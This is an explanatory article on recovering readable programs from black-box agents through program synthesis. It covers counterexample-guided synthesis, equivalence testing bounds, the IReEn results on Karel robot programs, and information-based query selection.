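# Recovering readable programs from black-box agents by program synthesis

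## The task and the kinds of access

Recovering a program from a black-box agent means writing source code that does what the agent does, based only on the agent's inputs and outputs. An outsider can observe a black box's outputs but not its code, weights or internal states. The agent might be a compiled binary, a neural network that steers a car, a game-playing system or a person. The task is a form of program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that meets a specification. Here the specification is a list of input-output pairs. Engineers who do the same job by hand call it reverse engineering.

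A readable program has uses that a recording of behaviour lacks. A person can see which conditions a decision depends on and work out what will happen in a new situation. Verification tools can check a property for all inputs at once, and an engineer can change one line and leave the rest alone. *IReEn* (Hajipour, Malinowski and Fritz, 2020) mentions software engineering, the analysis of binaries for security holes, and the interpretation of agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward). These benefits carry over to the agent only to the extent that the program matches it, and much of the technical difficulty is in finding out how closely it does.

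### The formal problem

Write f for the hidden function. For an agent that acts over time, f is its policy, the rule by which it picks an action from what it has observed. The investigator settles on a set P of possible programs, usually by adopting a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language built for one kind of task. Karel, a language for moving a robot around a grid, is a common test bed. Then come K input-output pairs, where O_k is the output that f returned on input I_k. Hajipour and colleagues state the search as a constrained minimisation:

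minimise Ω(p) over all p in P, subject to p(I_k) = O_k for k = 1, …, K

Ω is the quantity to be minimized, typically the length of the program. The program must agree with every pair, and Ω determines which of the programs that agree is selected. The choice of P matters as much as the examples do, because synthesis cannot recover a function that the language cannot express, however many pairs the investigator collects.

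The constraint also assumes clean data. One difference between program synthesis and ordinary machine learning, according to Jha and Seshia (2015) in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, is that synthesis typically takes the examples as correct and looks for an exact fit, while machine learning tolerates noise and some misclassification. If a person acts differently on two identical occasions, no program can satisfy the constraint, and the investigator has to settle for one that agrees with the person's behavior most of the time.

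Even with clean data, many programs fit any finite list of examples. If the only pair is 2 → 4, then x + 2, 2x and x² all fit. Adding 3 → 9 rules out x + 2 and 2x, but not a program that returns 0 when x is above 1,000 and x² otherwise. For any finite list, someone can write an exception that the examples don't cover. This ambiguity is a problem only when the programs that fit the examples differ on other inputs. The expressions x·x and x² compute the same function, so no observation could separate them, and it doesn't matter which one the search returns.

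Programs that fit the examples but are wrong on other inputs are common in practice. *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to reconstruct hidden Python functions, starting from ten examples of each. Of the first programs that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote, 67.6% reproduced all ten examples, but only 38.9% passed a testing tool that searched for inputs on which the program and the hidden function gave different outputs. More than four in ten of the programs that fitted the examples were therefore wrong.

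Short programs are preferable partly because a long enough program can store the examples in a table without predicting anything about other inputs. A counting argument also favors them. A program that disagrees with f on a share e of inputs fits n random examples with probability (1−e)^n. At most 2^b programs can be written in b bits, so the chance that any bad one among them fits is at most 2^b × (1−e)^n. Keeping that chance under 5%, with e at 3%, takes about 1,240 examples for 50-bit programs and about 2,370 for 100-bit programs. *Occam's razor* (1987) shows more generally that an efficient method for finding a nearly smallest hypothesis consistent with the observations is enough for learning in the formal sense Leslie Valiant defined in 1984.

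*"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* argues that this result only seems to depend on simplicity. The counting step uses only the number of candidates, so any list of 2^b programs would have the same guarantee, however long and convoluted the programs, provided that someone fixed the list before seeing the data. The argument therefore supports committing to a small set of programs in advance. Short programs are also easier to read, but that is a separate advantage.

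### Estimating equivalence

Two programs are functionally equivalent if they give the same output on every input. Wei and colleagues point out that equivalence is undecidable, which means no algorithm can check it for every pair of programs, even with the source code of both. With a black box, one program's source code is missing, and the only way to confirm equivalence is to try every input. For a function of a single 64-bit number, that would take nearly 600 years at a billion queries a second.

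Researchers estimate whether a recovered program is equivalent to the hidden one. Hajipour and colleagues call it approximately equivalent if it gives the same outputs as the hidden program on 100 random inputs not used in the search. They chose 100 because the number of programs that passed had stopped changing by that many inputs.

Passing 100 independent tests rules out, at 95% confidence, a disagreement rate above about 3% between the program and the box, and at 99% confidence, a rate above about 4.5%. A program that disagrees with the box on a share e of inputs passes n independent tests with probability (1−e)^n, and setting (1−e)^100 equal to 0.05 gives e ≈ 0.03. This is the formula from the counting argument without the factor 2^b, which is dropped because the program is already fixed before testing. Lowering the bound to 0.1% at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 tests. *Some conservative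 stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes the same calculation for the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, where 4,603 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand demands.

The bound holds only for the distribution that the tests came from. In the reactor case, the parties had agreed that a simulator could produce demands statistically representative of real operation. Such an agreement rarely exists for a recovered program. If the hidden function treats one particular 64-bit number specially, as a program with a secret password would, random tests will almost certainly miss that number. The estimated disagreement will then be close to zero, which is correct for random inputs but does not apply to inputs chosen by someone who knows the password.

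Repeated testing also weakens the bound. Littlewood and Wright observe that a system put through the same test repeatedly will eventually pass, whatever its true failure rate. A synthesizer (the search procedure or trained model that proposes programs) can produce hundreds of candidates. A candidate that is wrong on 5% of inputs has a 0.6% chance of passing 100 tests, but if 200 such independent candidates are each tested on a fresh batch, the chance that at least one passes is about 70%. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) describes Dana Angluin's remedy, which is to lengthen the test with each new candidate. For a 3% error rate and 95% confidence, the first candidate is tested on 123 samples and the tenth on 331, which keeps the total risk over all rounds under 5%.

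### What the investigator can see

Work on auditing AI systems usually sorts access into three grades. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, and white-box access adds full access, including to the weights, the activations (the intermediate values that a network computes on the way to its output) and the ability to retrain. Finer distinctions matter for recovering programs, as a toy example shows. Suppose a box holds a secret whole number t between 1 and 1,000 and outputs "yes" exactly when its input is at least t. The investigator knows all of this except the value of t, and wants to find it.

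The weakest form of access is traces alone, which are recorded sequences of what an agent observed and did. If t is 700 and the box only receives inputs below 100 in normal use, no number of these traces will reveal t.

With free queries, the investigator chooses the inputs and can find t in about ten steps by halving the range each time. Random inputs take about 1,500 draws on average, because they determine t only once both t−1 and t have been drawn. Free queries therefore help little unless the investigator chooses them well. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) makes a similar point about testing large models from outside, arguing that sampling cannot cover the vast input space efficiently, so results depend on the evaluator's technique. Some methods address this by choosing each query for the information it is expected to provide.

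Crafted examples are input-output pairs that someone picked with knowledge of the hidden program. Here two are enough, t−1 with output "no" and t with output "yes". Jha and Seshia measure how many are needed with the teaching dimension, a term from learning theory for the smallest number of examples with which a teacher can single out any program in a given class. Crafted examples look exactly like ordinary ones, so the help they give is easy to overlook. Hajipour and colleagues argue that most of the recent work before theirs had relied on them without saying so, by using examples designed to make every branch of the hidden program run. Designing such a set requires access to the program.

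Some boxes return more than a decision. If this one also returned a score equal to its input minus t, a single query would reveal t. Real examples of such scores include the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words and a game-playing agent's value estimates, which forecast how well each position or move will turn out. The boundary between black-box and grey-box access is partly a convention. The 2026 work on external access classifies log-probabilities as grey-box access, along with activations, but sometimes includes a model's written chain of thought in black-box access.

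Finally, someone with the weights can read t without querying the agent, if they can find it. In a neural network, t may be spread over thousands of unlabelled numbers, so the task changes from guessing a program from behaviour to decoding one. Crafted examples and all stronger kinds of access count as privileged, and success rates obtained with and without privileged access measure different things.

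### The counterexample loop

Many methods for recovering programs use the same loop. The synthesizer proposes a candidate program that fits the known examples, and a test compares the candidate with the black box on further inputs. If the two disagree on an input, the method adds that input, called a counterexample, and the box's output to the examples, and the synthesizer tries again.

The loop comes from a setting where the synthesizer had the full specification. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) presented SKETCH, a language in which a programmer writes a slow but obviously correct specification and a fast program with holes in it, and the synthesizer fills the holes. One example takes a word of bits and returns a word with a single 1, at the position of the rightmost 0. The sketch is NOT(x + a) AND (x + b), where x is the input and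 a and b are the holes.

On four-bit words there are 256 possible pairs of constants. For the input 0000, the correct output is 0001. The pair a = 14, b = 15 gives that output, so the synthesizer may propose it. The verifier then finds that on input 0001 this pair gives 0000, where the specification gives 0010. Adding that input to the examples rules out the pair. If the inputs 0000, 0001, 0011 and 0111 are added in turn, the number of surviving pairs falls from 256 to 27, 9, 3 and then 1. The remaining pair, a = 0 and b = 1, is correct on all sixteen inputs.

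The loop also needed few rounds on problems of realistic size. For one version of an error-detecting code with 32 input bits, Solar-Lezama and colleagues report that it settled 512 unknown bits in 25 rounds, although there were more than four billion possible inputs. Two years later, in *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures*, Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík extended the method to concurrent programs and called it counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), the name still used today.

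The 2006 verifier could prove a candidate right on every input because it had access to the specification and the inputs had a fixed size. A black box comes with no specification. In *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (2010), Jha, Gulwani and colleagues came closer to the black-box case. They assembled loop-free programs from a stock of components and used the method to deobfuscate malware, recovering clear code from code that had been deliberately scrambled. As Jha and Seshia describe it, a solver takes a candidate that fits all the examples so far and looks for a different program that also fits them, along with an input on which the two differ. Running the hidden function on that input eliminates at least one of the two. The solver can find the input without knowing the hidden code. When it can find no such alternative program, the remaining candidate must still be checked,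 because the components may not be able to express the hidden function.

Checking whether a candidate program is correct is the weak point. Jha and Seshia distinguish a correctness query, which always returns a counterexample if the candidate is wrong, from a counterexample query, which may not. An investigator who can only run tests on a black box generally has only the counterexample query. The range of the tests also matters. Jha and Seshia prove that a learner with unlimited memory can learn strictly less if every counterexample must be smaller than some correct example it has already seen. Testing a recovered program only on inputs of familiar size can therefore leave errors that no number of further rounds will remove.

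### Fidelity and performance

When an agent has a goal, we can score a recovered program on fidelity, meaning how often it does what the agent does, or on performance, meaning how well it does the task. Suppose an agent reaches its goal from 80% of starting positions. A program that reaches the goal from all of them performs better, but it must behave differently from the agent in at least a fifth of those positions. This may suit someone who wants to replace the agent, but someone who wants to predict the agent needs a program that reproduces its failures.

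High fidelity doesn't guarantee good performance. A driving program that matches the agent on 99% of steps can still crash if the other 1% are the steps where the agent brakes. If disagreements are independent, a program with 99% agreement per step has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without departing from the agent. After the first departure, it may reach a situation the agent never encountered, so there would be no recorded trace to compare it with.

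## Karel programs recovered from random inputs

Hajipour and colleagues built IReEn (iterative reverse-engineering) to recover small robot programs from 50 random inputs and their outputs. They presented it at a workshop in 2020 and revised the paper in 2021. In its best setting, IReEn found a functionally equivalent program for 78% of the hidden programs, and they conclude that it outperforms earlier work that relied on crafted examples. The black box here contains a program, so researchers can compare each recovered program with the original, which is impossible with most agents.

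### The language and the dataset

Richard Pattis introduced Karel in 1981 as a language for teaching programming. A robot stands on a rectangular grid and faces north, south, east or west. Some cells contain walls, and others hold small piles of markers. The robot can move one cell forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker or pick one up. A program can test whether the way is clear in front, to the left or to the right, and whether the robot's own cell holds a marker. These tests go into *if*, *if-else* and *while* statements, and a *repeat* statement runs a block a fixed number of times, up to 19. One program that Hajipour and colleagues give as an example lays a trail of markers up to the next wall:

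```
def run():
    putMarker()
    while(frontIsClear()):
        move()
        putMarker()
```

The version of Karel that researchers use has no variables or subroutines. Apart from its current place in the code, a program can store information only by changing the grid.

An input is a starting grid, and the output is the grid after the program finishes. The investigator doesn't see the steps in between. A program crashes if it drives the robot into a wall or tries to pick up a marker where there is none, so only some grids are valid inputs for a given program. IReEn's 50 inputs are all valid, and collecting them from a real black box could take more than 50 queries.

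The hidden programs come from a dataset that Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues generated by sampling Karel programs at random (*Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*, 2018). It has 1,116,854 programs for training, 2,500 for validation and 2,500 for testing. Each program comes with six input-output pairs. Five serve as the specification, and the sixth is held out to test the synthesizer's answer.

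### How the examples leak information

Bunel and colleagues crafted the six pairs for each program by running it on many random grids and keeping six whose runs together reached every conditional.

How the input grids are selected can give information about the hidden program. Suppose that in all five pairs the robot moves one cell forward and nothing else changes. The program could be a single *move*, or it could be "if there is a marker here, pick it up; then move", with no marker under the robot in any of the five grids. If the grids are random, both explanations remain possible. But if someone picked the grids to exercise the whole program, the longer program would probably have produced at least one pair in which a marker disappears, so the absence of such a pair is evidence for the single *move*. A synthesizer trained on a million sets of crafted examples can learn to assume that whatever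 the examples don't show isn't in the program, which is wrong for random examples.

The leak is only partial, because the examples do not always run every branch of the program. *Neural Program Synthesis with Query* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that five examples run 86.57% of a program's branches on average, and six run 87.99%. The shortfall may arise because a program can reach a conditional in every example and still never take one of its two branches.

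### The synthesizer

IReEn uses the neural network that Bunel and colleagues designed for this dataset. It has an encoder, which turns examples into numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into a program. The encoder is a convolutional network, a type common in image processing. It receives each cell of a grid as 16 yes-or-no features, such as "robot facing north", "wall" or "two markers", and compresses each pair of input and output grids into 512 numbers.

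The decoder writes the program one token (a word or symbol) at a time. Five copies of it run in parallel, one per example. At each step, the network takes the largest value in each position across the five copies and converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. A beam search looks for likely complete programs by extending many partial programs at once and keeping only the most probable ones after each token (64 in IReEn).

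In standard training, the network learns to give the highest possible probability to the program that generated the examples. Bunel and colleagues point out a flaw in this objective and call it program aliasing. "Repeat four times: put a marker, move, turn left" and "while there is no marker here: put a marker, move, turn left" both draw a square of four markers on an empty grid. If the dataset contains the *repeat* version, training penalizes the *while* version, even though it fits the example equally well. They therefore trained a second version of the network by reinforcement learning, with a reward for any program that fits all six pairs. This raised the share of test programs solved on the first guess from 71.91% to 77.12%. The share of guesses identical to the hidden program fell from 39.94% to 32.17%.

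### The search loop

The network takes only five examples at a time, and five random examples often miss part of a program. IReEn therefore collects 50 examples and varies which five the network receives.

1. Run the hidden program on 50 random valid grids and record the outputs.
2. Choose five of the 50 pairs at random and give them to the synthesizer, which proposes candidate programs.
3. Run every candidate on all 50 inputs and count how many outputs it reproduces.
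4. Save the best candidate if it beats the best one so far.
5. Take the next five pairs from those that this round's best candidate got wrong, and return to the synthesizer. After ten rounds, return the best program found.

Hajipour and colleagues found that it worked better to keep the highest-scoring candidate even if it produced a wrong output. In principle a single wrong output should disqualify a candidate, but applying that rule could leave a round with no candidates.

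An invented example shows how the loop can find a missing branch. Suppose the hidden program is "if there is a marker here, pick it up; then move", and the robot starts on a marker in one random grid out of ten. The chance that none of the five initial examples triggers the branch is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If none does, the synthesizer will probably propose a plain *move*, which fits all five. The chance that none of the 50 examples triggers the branch is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. On average, five of the 50 grids will have a marker under the robot, so *move* scores about 45 out of 50, and the next round starts from the five failures.

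In each of those five pairs, a marker disappears from the robot's starting cell. Two short programs now fit the examples, the hidden program and "pick up a marker; then move" without any condition. The scoring step separates them, because the unconditional version crashes on the 45 grids with no marker and scores 5, while the hidden program scores 50. The loop succeeds if the hidden program is among the candidates. If it isn't, and the unconditional version scores highest, the next five examples will come from the 45 grids without a marker. The rounds could then alternate between the two types of grid without giving the synthesizer both at once.

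The loop resembles counterexample-guided synthesis, but IReEn replaces the old five examples with a new five instead of adding to them, and relies on the scoring step to enforce the rest. Its counterexamples also all come from the original 50 pairs. In the experiments, the loop never chooses a new input, unlike the learned queries of Huang and colleagues, although Hajipour and colleagues describe the method as gradually querying more relevant inputs. If a branch runs in one grid out of 100, all 50 examples will miss it about 60% of the time, and more rounds cannot help.

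The other part of the method is fine-tuning, which is further training of a network that already works. Hajipour and colleagues first trained the synthesizer on the crafted examples of the original dataset. They then gave it random examples of training programs, selected the cases where its answer didn't fit the examples, and trained it further on 100,000 pairings of random examples with the correct program. This is meant to correct the rule that a program contains nothing the examples don't show. With random examples, the synthesizer sometimes has to write a branch that none of its five examples exercised, but it shouldn't add unused branches everywhere. Hajipour and colleagues found that training in this order could work better than training on random examples from the start.

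### Results

Work on Karel uses three measures of accuracy. *Exact match* requires the recovered program to match the hidden one token for token. *Generalization* requires it to give the right output on the five specification examples and the held-out sixth. *Functional equivalence*, which Hajipour and colleagues introduced for this task, compares the two programs on 100 unused random inputs.

| Method | Generalization, top-1 / top-50 | Functional equivalence, top-1 / top-50 | Exact match, top-1 / top-50 |
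|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 57.12% / 71.48% | 49.36% / 63.72% | 34.96% / 40.92% |
| Random, fine-tuned | 64.72% / 77.64% | 55.64% / 70.12% | 39.44% / 45.4% |
| Random, ten rounds | 76.20% / 85.28% | 61.64% / 73.24% | 40.95% / 44.99% |
| Random, fine-tuned, ten rounds | 78.96% / 88.39% | 65.55% / 78.08% | 44.51% / 48.11% |
| Crafted examples | 73.12% / 86.28% | 55.04% / 68.72% | 40.08% / 43.08% |

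"Top-1" means the method considers only the synthesizer's most probable program. "Top-50" means it considers the 50 most probable, scores them on the examples and submits the best one. Other work often uses top-50 more leniently, to mean that at least one of the 50 programs is right, whether or not the method can identify it. In *Improving Neural Program Synthesis with Inferred Execution Traces*, Shin, Polosukhin and Song compared the lenient version with a search that submits the first program to pass the five examples. With their copy of the Bunel network, the lenient version gave 85.8% generalization and the search gave 84.6%, so the choice makes little difference on this dataset.

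Fine-tuning alone raises top-50 functional equivalence by 6.4 percentage points over the result for random examples, the ten rounds alone raise it by 9.5, and IReEn, which combines the two, raises it by 14.4.

For the full method at top-50, generalization is ten points higher than functional equivalence, so a good number of programs passed six examples but failed on a larger set. Exact match is 30 points lower than functional equivalence, so in roughly 30% of cases the method returned a program that passed all 100 tests but was written differently from the hidden one. In one such case, the hidden program turned the robot right five times, put down two markers and moved. The recovered program put down two markers, turned right once and moved. Four right turns bring the robot back to its original direction, so the final grid is always the same, and the recovered program is easier to read.

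Hajipour and colleagues report results only for the whole test set, but some types of program are much easier to recover than others. Shin and colleagues break down the Bunel network's results on the same test set, with crafted examples. The network solved all of the programs without control flow, which make up 26.4% of the set. It solved 91.3% of programs with loops but no conditionals and 87.4% of those with conditionals but no loops. The figures imply that it solved only about 61% of programs with both, which make up 28% of the set. It also solved 99.5% of the shortest programs and 48.6% of the longest.

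A program without control flow performs the same actions on every grid and has no branches for random examples to miss, so this quarter of the test set is a weak test of how hard black-box recovery is. If the full IReEn method also solved all of these programs, its 78% overall would mean it solved about 70% of the others.

### Whether random examples beat crafted ones

Hajipour and colleagues compare IReEn's 78.08% with the 68.72% for crafted examples and conclude that IReEn exceeds prior work that had privileged information. The numbers are right, but the two methods differ in more than the kind of example. The crafted-example synthesizer received five examples and made one pass without fine-tuning, while IReEn used 50 examples to choose among candidates, made ten passes and had a fine-tuned network. Hajipour and colleagues did not test crafted examples under the same conditions, for instance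 by giving the synthesizer five and using 45 more for scoring.

Even the top-1 figures are not directly comparable. IReEn keeps the best program across rounds, so its top-1 result of 65.55% comes from up to ten guesses checked against 50 examples, while the 55.04% for crafted examples comes from one guess. The fairest comparison in the table is with the fine-tuned network before any iteration, which also makes one guess from five examples, without using the other 45. It scores 55.64%, so random and crafted examples are about equal at that point. Without fine-tuning, random examples do 5.7 points worse.

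Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison, training separate synthesizers on random and on crafted examples, and found a larger gap. With the Bunel design, exact match was 29.44% for random examples and 41.16% for crafted ones. With a later design, functional equivalence was 32.28% and 47.60%. (Their version of functional equivalence also uses 100 examples, including the five given to the synthesizer.) The network trained only on random examples thus remained about 15 points behind in functional equivalence, whereas the one that Hajipour and colleagues trained on crafted examples first and random ones afterwards caught up. The experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast fits Hajipour and colleagues' observation that crafted examples are a better start for training.

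Training on crafted examples is consistent with the black-box claim because the examples come from programs the researchers generated themselves and contain no information about the particular program in the box. It does add work, since someone needs a large supply of programs in the right language before the first query.

Iteration also helps methods that use crafted examples. In *Synthesize, Execute and Debug*, Gupta, Christensen and colleagues (2020) added a second network that repairs failed candidates. It receives the candidate, the examples and a record of what the candidate did on each grid, and it keeps, deletes, inserts or replaces one token at a time. A search continues from the most promising version until a version passes all five examples or the search reaches 100 attempts. Repairing the Bunel network's output cut the share of test programs that failed the generalization test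 from 22% to 14.28%. The drop was larger, from 39% to 16.12%, when the synthesizer supplied only one program to repair. Synthesis and repair used only the five crafted examples.

Stronger methods that used crafted examples already existed when IReEn appeared. In *Execution-Guided Neural Program Synthesis*, Chen, Liu and Song (2019) had the synthesizer run each statement as soon as it was written and use the resulting grid to choose the next one. With the same five examples per program, this method reached 86.04% generalization, and combining 15 separately trained networks reached 92%. IReEn reached 78.96% at top-1 and 88.39% at top-50.

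It is less clear that these methods would also win on functional equivalence, the stricter measure. When Huang and colleagues tested the design of Chen and colleagues with crafted examples, it scored 47.60%, slightly below the 48.52% of the older Bunel design. Its advantage on six examples disappeared on 100. So IReEn may well have had the best functional equivalence of its time, but Hajipour and colleagues claim more than the evidence supports. With this synthesizer, 50 random examples and a longer search more than make up for the loss of five crafted examples, though this doesn't show that the privileged information had stopped being useful.

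### How far the result would carry over

Every hidden "agent" in these experiments was a Karel program from the same random generator that produced the training programs. The language could therefore always express a perfect answer, and that answer was always of a type common in the synthesizer's training data. The exact-match scores reflect this, since the synthesizer reproduced the hidden text in nearly half of the cases even though a program's behavior doesn't determine the order of two interchangeable steps. Chen and colleagues remark that exact match largely measures how well the network has learned the generator's typical patterns.

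Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, retrained the Bunel network, which reached 73.52% generalization on the usual test set. They then tested it on the same programs with new grids, whose sizes, walls and markers were spread more evenly over the possible range. Accuracy fell to 27.9%, even though they had made sure that each program's five grids ran every branch. On grids crowded with large piles of markers, it fell as low as 0.04%. Running every branch is evidently not enough if the grids differ from those the network was trained on.

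Unfamiliar programs caused similar failures. The network solved 0.64% of programs with one *while* loop inside another, which are rare in the training data. It solved only 16% of programs with a single action, which should be the easiest. Shin and colleagues traced this to a filter in the dataset that required every training program to have at least two actions, including a *move*. The network solved four of 36 exercises that teachers had written for students. Many of the exercises needed long programs, and they came with fewer than five examples, often just one. Training with a varying number of examples raised the number solved to 12.

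These results are for single guesses without IReEn's loop, which might recover some of the lost accuracy. But IReEn uses the same architecture and training data, and Hajipour and colleagues drew their 50 inputs from the same distribution as the training grids. An investigator who can choose a box's inputs can do the same, but one who has only traces cannot. Neither can choose what type of program is inside. Shin and colleagues fixed part of the problem by retraining the network on more evenly spread grids, which raised accuracy on the grids crowded with markers from 0.04% to 68.99%.

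Hajipour and colleagues also used the hidden program to check whether the 100 test inputs ran all of its branches. This makes the reported scores more trustworthy, because a candidate with a missing branch is less likely to pass. An investigator studying a real black box could not make this check, so a rare branch could go unnoticed in both the 50 search examples and the 100 tests.

If the black box were a neural network controlling a robot, the same loop would still apply, because proposing programs, scoring them on recorded behavior and concentrating on the failures doesn't require knowing what is inside. Keeping the best imperfect candidate would become more important, because a neural policy seldom corresponds exactly to a short program. Functional equivalence, which gives no credit for partial matches, would be close to zero for every candidate, so the useful measure would be fidelity,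 the share of outputs that match, such as 46 out of 50.

The trained synthesizer wouldn't carry over to another domain, because it accepts only Karel grids and writes only Karel programs. A new domain would need a new language, a large set of random programs in that language, and retraining, and the random programs might behave nothing like a trained policy. Hajipour and colleagues note that earlier methods for turning neural policies into programs covered only a few tasks with simple program structures. Karel's conditions also test only the robot's own cell and its immediate surroundings. If a neural agent reacts to something on the far side of the grid, a Karel program would have to move the robot there to check for it, and that movement could change the outcome.

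Random inputs would also be harder to define. A random Karel grid is a reasonable place for a Karel robot, but a random camera image is mostly noise, and a driving policy's response to noise is weak evidence of how it drives. The investigator would need a simulator that can start the agent in many realistic situations. The agent would also have to respond the same way each time, an assumption that Huang and colleagues state for their method. If the agent picks some of its actions at random, a correct program can fail an example by chance, and the next round of the loop will be wasted on accounting for that failure.

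## Choosing inputs that tell programs apart

Hajipour and colleagues drew all 50 of their Karel inputs at random, then reused the ones that a candidate program got wrong. An investigator who can query the box could instead choose each new input based on the answers so far. This matters most when queries are limited, for instance because each answer takes up a person's time. The usual way to choose a query is by how much information its answer is expected to give about which program is in the box.

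### The value of a query

Suppose eight equally likely candidate programs remain. Singling out one takes three yes-or-no answers, so the uncertainty, or entropy, is 3 bits. On one input, four candidates output "yes" and four output "no". Either answer leaves four candidates and 2 bits of uncertainty, so this query gives 1 bit of information.

On another input, seven candidates output "yes" and one outputs "no". A "no" has probability 1/8, identifies the program, and gives 3 bits of information. A "yes" has probability 7/8, removes one candidate, and gives log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. The average gain is about 0.54 bits, roughly half that of the even split.

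For a deterministic box, if the candidates together give probability P(a) to answer a, the expected gain is:

−Σ P(a) log₂ P(a), summed over the possible answers a

The expected information from a query is the entropy of its answer. In *Information-theoretic User Interaction*, Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020) therefore propose asking the question whose answer is most uncertain. When the unknown is a threshold, this rule amounts to binary search. A query with more than two possible outputs can give more than one bit. If eight equally likely candidate programs all leave a Karel grid in different final states, one query on that grid gives all 3 bits needed to identify the right program.

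The rule fails for a box that acts at random. If the box answers yes or no with equal probability on some input, the answer is maximally uncertain but doesn't help identify the program inside.

Choosing the best next query each time doesn't always produce the best sequence. Huang and colleagues give an example with eight programs and four possible queries. Each query splits the programs 4 to 4, so all four are equally good first choices by this rule. Three of the queries together identify any program in exactly three steps. Starting with the fourth takes 3.25 queries on average and sometimes four, because every other query then splits the remaining four programs 3 to 1. Finding the best complete plan is NP-hard, as Tiwari and colleagues show, so most methods still choose one query at a time, even though this sometimes takes more queries than necessary.

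### Disagreement as a guide

Calculating the exact entropy would require considering every program that fits the examples. Tiwari and colleagues mention that a typical language for transforming data can contain 10²⁰ programs that fit a single example, so in practice methods use a sample of these programs.

*Query by committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) introduced this idea for simple learning machines. The method trains several learners on the same data and queries an input that half classify as positive and half as negative. One test problem was a game of guessing a number from "higher" and "lower" answers. With random inputs, the information per query falls toward zero, because more and more of them land where the answer is already certain. When a committee chooses the inputs, the information per query approaches a constant, and the error falls exponentially with the number of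 queries.

Seung and colleagues found their queries by drawing random inputs until one split the committee, which takes longer as the learners improve. They suggested that constructing queries directly might work better.

*Selecting Representative Examples for Program Synthesis* (Pu, Miranda and colleagues, 2017) used a neural network to pick examples from a large existing set. Given the examples already chosen, the network predicted how probable each remaining one was, and the method added the least probable. Huang and colleagues point out that such approaches need a set of inputs small enough to list, which rules out Karel's grids.

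### A network that constructs the queries

Huang and colleagues trained a network to draw the next grid itself. It works as follows:

1. The network starts from a fixed signal, an empty grid with the robot in the middle.
2. An encoder turns each example so far into a normal distribution over a space of programs, and the network merges these into one distribution.
3. A decoder turns the merged distribution into a new 16-by-16 grid with walls, markers and a robot.
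4. The hidden program runs on that grid, and the input and output join the examples. The process stops after five queries.

In its ideal form, the space in step 2 has one coordinate for every possible input. A program's position is the complete list of its outputs, so functionally equivalent programs occupy the same point, and the distance between two programs is the number of inputs on which their outputs differ. The programs that fit a set of examples form a region, which shrinks with each new example.

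The ideal space is far too large to compute, so Huang and colleagues trained one network to map a program's text to a point with 256 coordinates and another to map examples to a normal distribution in the same space. The distribution's center and spread represent the region.

Multiplying two normal distributions gives a narrower one, much as intersecting two regions gives a smaller one. The query network only approximates this, using a learned weighted average of the centers and of the logarithms of the variances. An average can't be smaller than its smallest member, so the design doesn't force uncertainty to shrink with each example. Huang and colleagues found that uncertainty in the trained network did shrink as examples were added, quickly on Karel and slowly on list processing.

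The training objective is a matching test called InfoNCE, which Aäron van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018. For a batch of N programs, each with its own queried examples, the network has to work out which program produced which examples. The loss L is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the network gives to the right program. It sets a lower limit on the mutual information, meaning the expected information that the examples carry about the program:

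mutual information ≥ log N − L

Reducing the loss therefore raises the guaranteed minimum. With the batches of 128 that Huang and colleagues used for Karel, that minimum can't exceed 7 bits, but singling out one of a million equally likely programs takes about 20. In the test, the network also has to tell a program only from 127 others drawn at random, most of which probably behave quite differently. This gives it little direct training in separating programs that behave almost the same way.

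To avoid the trap in the example with four queries, Huang and colleagues trained the network on whole sequences. They summed the losses from all the steps and passed corrections back from later queries to earlier ones, so the network could learn to choose a first query that made the second more useful. Training began with one query per program and increased to five. The network also tended to repeat queries, so they gave it the step number as an extra input and rewarded queries from which a classifier could recover that number.

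Huang and colleagues then used the finished network to generate five examples per program, and trained two existing synthesizers on the result.

| Synthesizer and measure | Random | Crafted | Queried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunel and colleagues, exact match | 29.44% | 41.16% | 41.12% |
| Bunel and colleagues, functional equivalence | 33.08% | 48.52% | 46.64% |
| Chen and colleagues, exact match | 26.08% | 37.36% | 38.68% |
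| Chen and colleagues, functional equivalence | 32.28% | 47.60% | 48.48% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that queried examples are comparable to crafted ones, and the Karel results support this. The differences are under two points and go both ways, and sampling error alone is about one point per figure on 2,500 test programs. Queried examples beat random ones by 12 to 16 points. Choosing them didn't require seeing the hidden program, although the query network needed many training programs from the same generator.

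### Where queried examples fall short

The second task was to recover short programs that process lists of integers. One such program keeps the negative numbers, multiplies them by four, sorts them and reverses the order. Huang and colleagues used PCCoder, a synthesizer that searches with guidance from a neural network, and gave it five seconds per problem. Under one stopping rule, the search ended at any program that fit the five examples, and under the other it ended only at the hidden program.

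| Functional equivalence | Random | Crafted | Queried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step programs, stop at first fit | 52.03% | 80.26% | 68.20% |
| Four-step programs, stop at hidden program | 50.65% | 81.21% | 81.56% |
| Up to 12 steps, stop at first fit | 24.49% | 39.88% | 32.94% |
| Up to 12 steps, stop at hidden program | 22.61% | 38.51% | 38.63% |

An investigator with a real black box can use only the first rule, because the second requires knowing the hidden program. Under the first rule, queried examples are 12 points behind crafted ones on the four-step programs. Huang and colleagues emphasize the second rule, under which queried examples slightly beat crafted ones.

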